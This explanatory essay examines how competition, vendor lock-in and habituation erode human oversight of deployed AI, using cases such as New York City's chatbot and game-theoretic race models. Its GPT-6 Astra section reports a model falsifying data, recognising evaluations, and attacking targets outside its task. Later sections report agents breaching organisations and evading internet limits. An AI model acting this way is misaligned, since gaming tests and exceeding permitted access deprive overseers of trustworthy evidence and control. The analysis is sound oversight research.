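# How competition, procurement and habit weaken human oversight of deployed AI

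## How deployed AI systems are corrected, and what selection pressure means

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what it does and can stop, change or replace it. A system can pass its developer's tests and still go wrong in use, and lawmakers count on people to catch what the tests miss. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its output or its use creates a risk. They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it.

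Correction means dealing with one particular fault. People must notice the fault, understand it, decide to act, and carry out the decision. If any of these four steps fails, the fault remains.

A chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023 slowly went through all four. Mayor Eric Adams's administration intended it to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city advertised it as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages.

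Journalists noticed the fault in March 2024, about five months after the launch, by asking the chatbot ordinary questions. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. Anyone at City Hall could have run the same test. That same month, the commissioner for small business services told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

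Understanding the fault was harder, at least from outside. The reporters asked a reader's question twice in identical words and got two answers, both very different from the one the reader had received. They could only guess that someone was altering the system. Microsoft and the city had better access. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that Microsoft said it was working with city staff to ground the answers in official documents. He also reported differences from other cities' chatbots that were likely part of the cause. Other cities had mostly restricted theirs to a narrower range of inputs, and Los Angeles curated its chatbot's content and did not use large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT.

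The city decided to keep the chatbot. Adams said that his team would fix the problems, and the city put a stronger disclaimer on the page. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that, even with the disclaimer, the chatbot answered yes when asked whether a business could use it for professional advice. The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the earlier reporting and suggested the chatbot as a way to save money.

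The city carried out the decision in about a week. By 4 February 2026 it had taken the chatbot down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website. More than 22 months had passed since the first report, and nearly all of that delay came at the deciding step, while the evidence was public.

Three parties usually share the work of correcting a deployed system. Users see single outputs and are well placed to notice a fault if they know enough to recognise one, but a shop owner who asks a chatbot about the law generally does not. The buying institution, here the city, decides whether to keep using the system and can normally switch it off. The developer can retrain the model or publish a new version, which a customer who only rents access cannot do. Understanding a fault often requires both the developer, who knows the model, and the institution, which knows the task. Gaube and colleagues give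 the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report, a system designer watches many cases for a slow loss of accuracy and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can insist on the retraining. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, an arrangement that looks like oversight on an organisation chart.

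### Three pressures on the four steps

Release pressure is what a developer stands to lose by releasing a model later than its rivals. It mainly weakens understanding and deciding. A developer that cuts its tests short knows less about how its model fails, and one that expects to lose customers by waiting has a reason to release the model despite the failures it knows about. Many developers have constrained themselves to some degree with a safety framework, a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release continues. They also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and which outsiders can check for signs of haste.

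Dependence on a supplier mainly makes corrections harder to carry out. When an institution buys an AI system, its staff learn to work with it, other software connects to it, and contracts run for years. The institution's switching cost is everything it would have to spend or give up to move to another supplier. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A locked-in customer may see and understand a fault, decide to leave, and still be running the system a year later. New York was lucky in this respect because the official web pages were still there and visitors could go back to them.

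Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, and it mainly makes people worse at noticing problems. Its two well-known forms with machines are automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it has been reliable, and automation bias, in which they accept its output over contrary evidence or their own judgement. Over a longer period, habituation can lead to deskilling, where people lose the ability to do a task, or never gain it, because a system does it for them. The problem is worse with AI agents, which take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, and may ask the user's permission many times an hour. The approval rate, the share of these requests that the user grants, is hard to interpret on its own, because a user who grants 98 requests in 100 may be careless or may have received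 98 good requests. The catch rate, the share of bad actions or outputs that a reviewer stops, is more informative, and an organisation can measure it with seeded errors, which are known faults that it places harmlessly among the real items.

These pressures can weaken oversight even when nobody wants it weakened. People respond to a deadline, a budget or a long run of correct answers, and each response may be reasonable on its own.

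### How a practice spreads without anyone choosing it

A selection pressure is a condition under which products, firms or practices with some trait spread at the expense of those without it. The idea comes from biology but also applies outside it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for selection to occur, and Hendrycks (2023) applied them to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Variation means the members of a population differ. Retention means later versions resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, imitation or gradual revision. Differing success (differential fitness, in biology) means some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks illustrates the conditions with web browsers. Developers kept adding features to existing browsers, users moved to the ones that worked better, and Internet Explorer died out even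 though Microsoft had made it hard to avoid for years. Its decline suggests that lock-in is not always permanent.

A habit of oversight can become rarer in the same way, even if no manager decides to abolish it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups of firms sell the same service with the same AI system, and each group starts with half the market. Firms in one group pay staff to check every output, and they grow by 5% a year. Firms in the other group skip the check, charge less and grow by 10%. If no firm changes its policy, the checking firms' share of the market falls to 39% after ten years and 28% after twenty.

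The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis of the three conditions, puts this in general form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a firm that checks and 0 for one that does not, w is the factor by which a firm grows in a year, and a bar marks an average weighted by market share, so z̄ is the checking firms' share of the market. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when checking firms grow faster than the others and negative when they grow more slowly. In the first year of the example it is −0.0125 and average growth is 1.075, so the checking firms' share falls by about 1.2 percentage points. The last term is the growth-weighted average of the changes that firms make in their own practice. It is zero in the example, but it would include changes that result from imitation, regulation or firms reconsidering their decisions. If errors drove away enough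 customers to cut the non-checking firms' growth to 4%, the covariance would turn positive, and the checking firms would hold 52% of the market after ten years. Whether checking spreads or declines therefore depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward, and the theory alone cannot predict it.

Hendrycks expects selection pressure to work against oversight. In the scenario he sketches, companies begin by checking AI output carefully, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction. They hand over broader tasks, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because AI is cheaper and faster than staff and companies that hold back lose ground to competitors. The AI systems that need the least human involvement therefore spread. He adds that systems that are easy to switch off, as New York's discontinued chatbot was, are less likely to survive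 than systems built into daily operations, which can persist without any wish to survive.

Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative. He supports it with the history of AI research, in which developers moved from hand-written rules that people could inspect, as in the chess program Deep Blue, to systems that learn from data in ways their makers do not fully understand. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but the claim that customers stop checking the systems they use needs separate evidence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same case but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it hardly counts as independent support.

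*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on institutions, whereas Hendrycks focuses mainly on AI systems. It argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is steering. For example, a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and would have less reason to do so if it were funded by taxes on AI profits. If AI replaces human labour, the explicit controls weaken too, since a strike by people whose work nobody needs has no force. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and the pressures in the economy,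 politics and culture to reinforce one another.

The argument is easy to recognise on a small scale. A clerk whose office told her to advise employers that they could keep their workers' tips might well have objected, and her objection would have been a form of informal oversight. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University made a related point to Offenhartz, saying that cities that replace a person with a chatbot lose accountability and get nothing in return. On a large scale the argument remains a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so by that measure the dependence on people that they fear losing still existed when they wrote.

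### Breeding, competition and safety

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are minimal and dog breeding meets them too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and in many breeds they have produced meekness and obedience, the opposite of what selection tends to produce in the wild. So far, people have controlled the selection of AI systems too. People at a company decided what to build, test and release after GPT-4; it did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. On this view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses. Boudry and Friederich do agree that AI systems that copied themselves and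 competed without human supervision would be dangerous.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he wrote that competition often forces people who are nominally in control to select what keeps them in business, even if they would choose differently when free to do so. A breeder whose customers want guard dogs, for example, must breed guard dogs or go out of business. Boudry and Friederich discuss market competition at length and reply that intelligent people still select according to criteria, which can include safety.

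The strength of this reply depends on the trait. The two sides mainly dispute selfishness and a drive to dominate, and on those traits Boudry and Friederich seem to have the stronger case, because hardly any customer wants an AI system that has them and developers have reason to remove them. The reply is much stronger for a low need for human involvement. Customers want that trait and often buy AI systems because of it, and a developer that refuses to supply it can expect a rival to do so. Selection for what customers like can also weaken oversight in another way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, but adds that it also makes AI sycophantic, inclined to please users by confirming what they already believe. Such a system will not seize power, but its users will have more trouble noticing its mistakes.

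Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI companies borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and makes the process less like natural selection. But borrowing makes working practices spread faster, because a firm can copy a rival's decision to drop a check immediately, before any firm that kept the check goes bankrupt.

The selection discussed here is among products, firms and practices that already exist. Training a model also involves selection, because an algorithm keeps the adjustments that improve the model's score, but whether this could produce a model with hidden aims is a separate question with its own literature. Another separate question is whether any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve itself because survival helps with almost every goal. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), treats that claim as distinct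 from the Darwinian argument and as resting on contested assumptions. Deadlines, contracts and habit can weaken oversight whatever the answer to either question.

Competition can also select for safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety above most things, regulators investigate accidents, and an airline that fails on safety may not survive. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They say nuclear power followed a similar course under strict regulation. In their view, competition selects for safety when customers prefer it, rules are stringent and companies are liable for harm. They concede that AI fits this pattern less well, because it has so many uses that regulators cannot list the ways it might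 fail, and because its makers don't understand it as well as engineers understand a reactor.

A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause and an airline. Errors by deployed AI systems can be harder to notice. A shop owner who kept his workers' tips on the advice of New York City's chatbot might first hear of the error from a lawyer, and even then the city would not have lost him as a customer.

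## How to tell whether competition shortened a release's safety testing

Users who cannot notice a model's errors depend on the people who tested it before release. Pressure to release a model can cut that testing short, and outsiders rarely know when it has because companies seldom publish how they chose a launch date. Outsiders can still use the public record of any release to look for answers to six questions. The questions start with facts about the tests, which are often in the system card, and then turn to the people and rules behind the release decision.

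| Question | Where to find the answer | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| How many days did testers have? | The card's sections on outside testing, testers' own reports, press accounts | A few days for a new flagship model, or no figure |
| Did they test the version that the company released? | Words such as "checkpoint", "near-final" or "final configuration" | An earlier version, with no repeat tests on the final one |
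| Which tests were unfinished on release day? | Phrases such as "we are investigating", testers' statements of limits, reports that appear later | An open question about a severe risk |
| Did the system card come with the release? | The dates of the card and the launch, and the card's change log | A card that appears weeks later |
| Who could have stopped the release? | The governance pages of the safety framework | Only the executives who wanted the launch |
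| May the company lower its requirements when a rival moves first? | Framework clauses on competitors or "marginal risk" | Yes, on its own judgement and without telling anyone |

The case that competition shortened testing is stronger when several answers are bad and there is also direct evidence of haste, such as staff accounts or a launch date that managers set before the test results were in. One bad answer is not enough to show it. A company may test briefly because its tests run faster than they used to, or because the new model differs little from the last one.

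### How testing times shrank

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but only days with its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, reports that the article had eight sources and links the haste to OpenAI's wish to keep its lead over rivals such as DeepSeek. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* took its headline from a current tester, who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Both summaries are based on the Financial Times article, so they count as one piece of evidence with it, though an article with eight sources is fairly strong.

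OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

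For some kinds of test, automation can justify a shorter testing period. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who run 300 tasks have a 74% chance of missing the fault (0.999³⁰⁰), while those who run 3,000 have a 5% chance. If software can run 3,000 tasks overnight, three days of testing in 2025 may reveal more rare faults than three months did in 2023.

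Other tests are hard to speed up. To find out what a determined user could get from a model, testers may fine-tune it, which means training a copy further on specialist material. This requires custom data and outside experts, and according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI has done it only on older, less capable models. It therefore helps to know which tests the testers ran as well as how many days they had.

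The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. A late card may mean that the company tested the model late or only that it wrote up the results late. Customers could not tell which, and until the card appeared they had to decide whether to use the model without seeing it.

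The Financial Times also reported that testers often received checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not confirm it.

The same difficulty arises with safeguards a company adds around a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it dealt with a problem in the model's defences against misuse and reported that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A company that has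 good reason to repair a model or its safeguards at the last minute also has good reason to give testers a few more days.

### Who can stop a release, and what a rival's release changes

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, appoints the group and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. Neither employees nor outside testers have a veto, so a worried tester has to persuade the chief executive or the board.

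Under another clause in the framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if a rival developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it. Rodriguez (2026), in a piece for 80,000 Hours, puts the clause in quotation marks as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but this is a paraphrase that omits all the conditions. Fortune (2025), reporting criticism of the clause, quoted a sentence from OpenAI's announcement that also gives only the permission, although the conditions come right after it.

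OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm. That is plausible, but the conditions for loosening those safeguards are weaker than they seem. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still keep its promise to be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk could require a higher score, and OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

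When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. This less noticed provision may matter more than the clause, because rivals' conduct can influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the announcement it requires. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, so a reader can check whether they mention what was already on the market.

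Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy set capability levels, listed the protections each level required, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it fell short. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. It relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of those reports, and it has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

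Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. It justified dropping the pledge by arguing that if one careful developer paused while its competitors went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time he did not think it made sense to bind the company unilaterally if its competitors were "blazing ahead".

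In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers with arguments that only Anthropic needs to find reasonable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained about trust, recalling that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account.

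Anthropic has a serious argument that a pause by the most careful firm could leave the field to less careful ones. But any developer can believe it is the careful one, and if all of them do, none of them pauses. The two policies also differ in what an outsider can check. OpenAI may use its clause only after a rival's release and must announce that it has done so. Anthropic's position depends on its own estimate of its lead, which outsiders can look for in its risk reports.

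### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

GPT-6 Astra is a good release to try the questions on because OpenAI published so much about it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but for two weeks OpenAI paused part of the training of the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's.

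On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. It restricted the most advanced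 cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

Outside testers had access to Astra for only a small part of those 27 days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, and for two of them it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version Apollo tested as near-final and representative. The card's account of UK AISI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people want it to, gives no number of days.

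Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs (0.17%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought contained remarks about being evaluated in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

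Suppose that Astra never falsifies data when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the 10,000 runs, its falsification rate in the other half was about 0.34%, which is still low. If it recognised 99% of them, the rate in the remainder was about 17%. A chain of thought shows only the awareness that a model writes down, and Transformer (2026) notes that Astra writes down less than its predecessors, so the true share of runs it recognised may be higher than 50.6%. Apollo would have needed time to build tests that Astra could not recognise, or to find out whether recognition changed its behaviour, because more runs of the same test would not have helped.

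UK AISI's findings were more worrying. It gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it attacked targets outside the task. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's chain of thought often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and the institute could not establish how far this explained the attacks. Its follow-up experiments were still running when OpenAI published the card. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute reported on 28 September that such attacks occurred in 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, and in 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's summary of the institute's work does not include this comparison. Customers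 could not read it until Astra had been on the market for more than three weeks.

In Rodriguez's simpler account, the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But Apollo commented only on what its own tests could prove about alignment, and did not say whether OpenAI had better evidence.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its engineers' past coding tasks with both models, and its monitoring software raised serious flags 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags without the tasks in which either model's chain of thought mentioned an evaluation. This is useful evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary engineering work. But excluding those tasks doesn't remove cases where a model recognized an evaluation without mentioning it in its chain of thought, and OpenAI itself describes the result as a weaker guide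 to use outside the company. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical reading on LessWrong, objects to concluding from such scores that Astra is better aligned. It argues that if OpenAI means the model did better on the evaluations, the company should say so.

On release day, OpenAI was also still investigating why Astra's chain of thought was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than those of earlier models. It was still developing tests of how separate agents communicate, a subject the July incident had raised. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all this in the card. It argued that Astra's better record of respecting restrictions justified the release despite the weaker monitoring. But that record came largely from tests, so the problem of test awareness affects this argument too.

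OpenAI published the card on the day of the release, which is the right answer to the fourth question. Six days later it revised the alignment section to warn more fully that finding no failures in its tests does not show the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a faulty setup had distorted. OpenAI was right to publish these corrections, but anyone who approved the model for use during the first week should read the change log.

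On the fifth question, the framework left the decision with OpenAI's leadership and board, but it included a rule that might have constrained them. When a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI halted some of the work and continued smaller-scale training and evaluations under stricter controls. It can point out that it designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, after strengthening its safeguards. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still describing the revision as future work. It is debatable whether a series of blog posts can specify a standard in the way the rule requires, and only OpenAI was in a position to decide.

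OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals in any of its August or September posts. Taken together, the answers support the criticism that outside testers had too little time to settle the most important questions about Astra's alignment, but they do not show that a competitor caused this. OpenAI had just accepted several weeks of delay, and no staff account like those of 2024 and 2025 links the three days to a rival's launch. OpenAI used the delay mostly to improve security, monitoring and resistance to misuse, and very little of the extra time went to Apollo.

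### What came before each delay

AI firms sometimes paused their work in 2026, which is the strongest evidence that they do not simply race ahead. OpenAI wrote that its pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident at between $4 million and $15 million. The lost weeks of training probably mattered more than that expense.

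How much a delay proves about testing depends on what came before it. If a company stops because of a test result, its tests can still change its decisions. If it stops only after an accident, the tests failed to prevent the accident, though the company did respond. If it stops only after journalists or officials have found out about the problem, it may have been ready to carry on.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it announced restrictions on Astra, after its evaluations over the previous few days had shown a large gain in cybersecurity capability. Nobody outside the company had forced it to impose them. It gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and kept its largest run on hold until the end of August.

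At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks. Halting outside evaluations may have been sensible after the breaches, but it also reduced outside testing during the halt.

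OpenAI paused again in late September, and accounts of the reason differ. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round limits on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents that OpenAI had disclosed hours before (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Because the September incident and the disclosure came so close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the pause.

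The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had abandoned a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cared only about speed could have released it with a warning in the system card. But the evidence would be stronger if the decision had not come within days of a public pause over agents that had overstepped their limits, when releasing a model with the same weakness would have been awkward.

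Accidents or exposure preceded most of these delays, but test results clearly drove two decisions, the August restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1. These two decisions are enough to reject the claim that competition always overrides safety concerns, but they are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a bad test result if there had been no recent accident.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

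OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, only about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Pressure to release quickly was probably strong. Zvi describes new models from Anthropic and Google in the same weekly issue as OpenAI's. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many capability tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Neon 61. With scores this close, a company that delayed a release by a few weeks could fall in the ranking.

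Zvi already had a post about the system card waiting to appear while users were still forming their first impressions, so the card was out by then, which is reassuring. Zvi also reports that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company.

The remaining questions should start from why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Anyone deciding whether to rely on GPT-6.2 should look in its system card for a test of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, and check whether outsiders repeated the test on the released version and how many days they had. A clear pass confirmed by outsiders would suggest that OpenAI used the extra month to repair the fault. Without one, it would be hard to explain how GPT-6.2 was ready for release in November, only a month after GPT-6.1 was unfit.

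## Why developers who want more testing still release early, and what would change that

A developer can want more testing and still release early, because waiting would lose it customers to a rival that does not wait. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in 2026, wrote in a post quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right for the world but feel that their firms are caught in a race. In his account, a firm that stops will be replaced by less conscientious ones, but a firm that carries on may help to cause enormous damage.

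### A race between two developers

Suppose two firms are about to release competing models, and each must either test fully or cut its tests short to release sooner. The numbers here are invented. The market is worth 100 points, which the firms split 50/50 if they release together. If one releases first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Short testing raises the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 10%, and the firm responsible for a failure loses 100 points.

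If both developers test fully, each gets 50 points of the market minus an expected loss of 2 from failures, which leaves 48. If only one cuts its tests short, it gets 70 − 10 = 60 and its rival gets 30 − 2 = 28. If both cut their tests short, they again release at the same time, and each gets 50 − 10 = 40.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 48, B 48 | A 28, B 60 |
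| **A cuts testing short** | A 60, B 28 | A 40, B 40 |

A firm earns 12 points more by cutting testing short, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 48 if the rival tests fully, and 40 instead of 28 if the rival doesn't. So both firms cut testing short and get 40 each, although both would prefer the 48 from full testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The chance that at least one of the two models fails seriously rises from 4% when both firms test fully to 19% when neither does. A promise to test fully makes no difference on its own, because either firm still gains 12 points by breaking it.

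A firm that cuts testing short gains 20 points of market but takes on 8 points of extra expected failure cost, because its chance of failure rises by 8 percentage points. Full testing becomes the better choice if a failure costs the firm more than 250 points, since 8% of 250 is 20, or if releasing first gains less than 8 points of market. A penalty of more than 12 points for cutting tests short would also work if it applied whether or not the model failed.

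Remedies act on different parts of this calculation. Lawsuits and lost reputation make a failure more damaging to the developer. A waiting period that binds every firm reduces the gain from being first, and audits backed by fines or a ban penalise developers for cutting testing short. Disclosure changes none of these incentives directly, but it can help customers, courts and rivals change them.

Lawsuits can deter a firm only up to the loss that would bankrupt it. The turning point of 250 is more than the whole market is worth, and a firm that goes bankrupt after losing 100 points has no reason to care about the other 150. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. A large award would raise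 the loss every developer expects from a failure, but probably not enough to reach the turning point.

Managers must also believe the 10% figure. If they persuade themselves that short testing raises the risk only to 4%, a failure would have to lose them 1,000 points before they chose to test fully. The tests they are tempted to skip are also the ones that would correct their estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting tests a little short to stay competitive.

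### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster follows that is equally bad for every team. Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

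Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them settle on the same safety level, s. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the trim also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. Gain and loss balance when

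s = µ / (e × n)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A technology in which skill matters more than shortcuts (a high µ) means more.

The percentages below are the chance of disaster according to their formulas with µ = 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
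|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can choose complete safety. On this view, capability rankings that put the top three models within a few points of one another are bad for safety, because each developer can see how little time it has.

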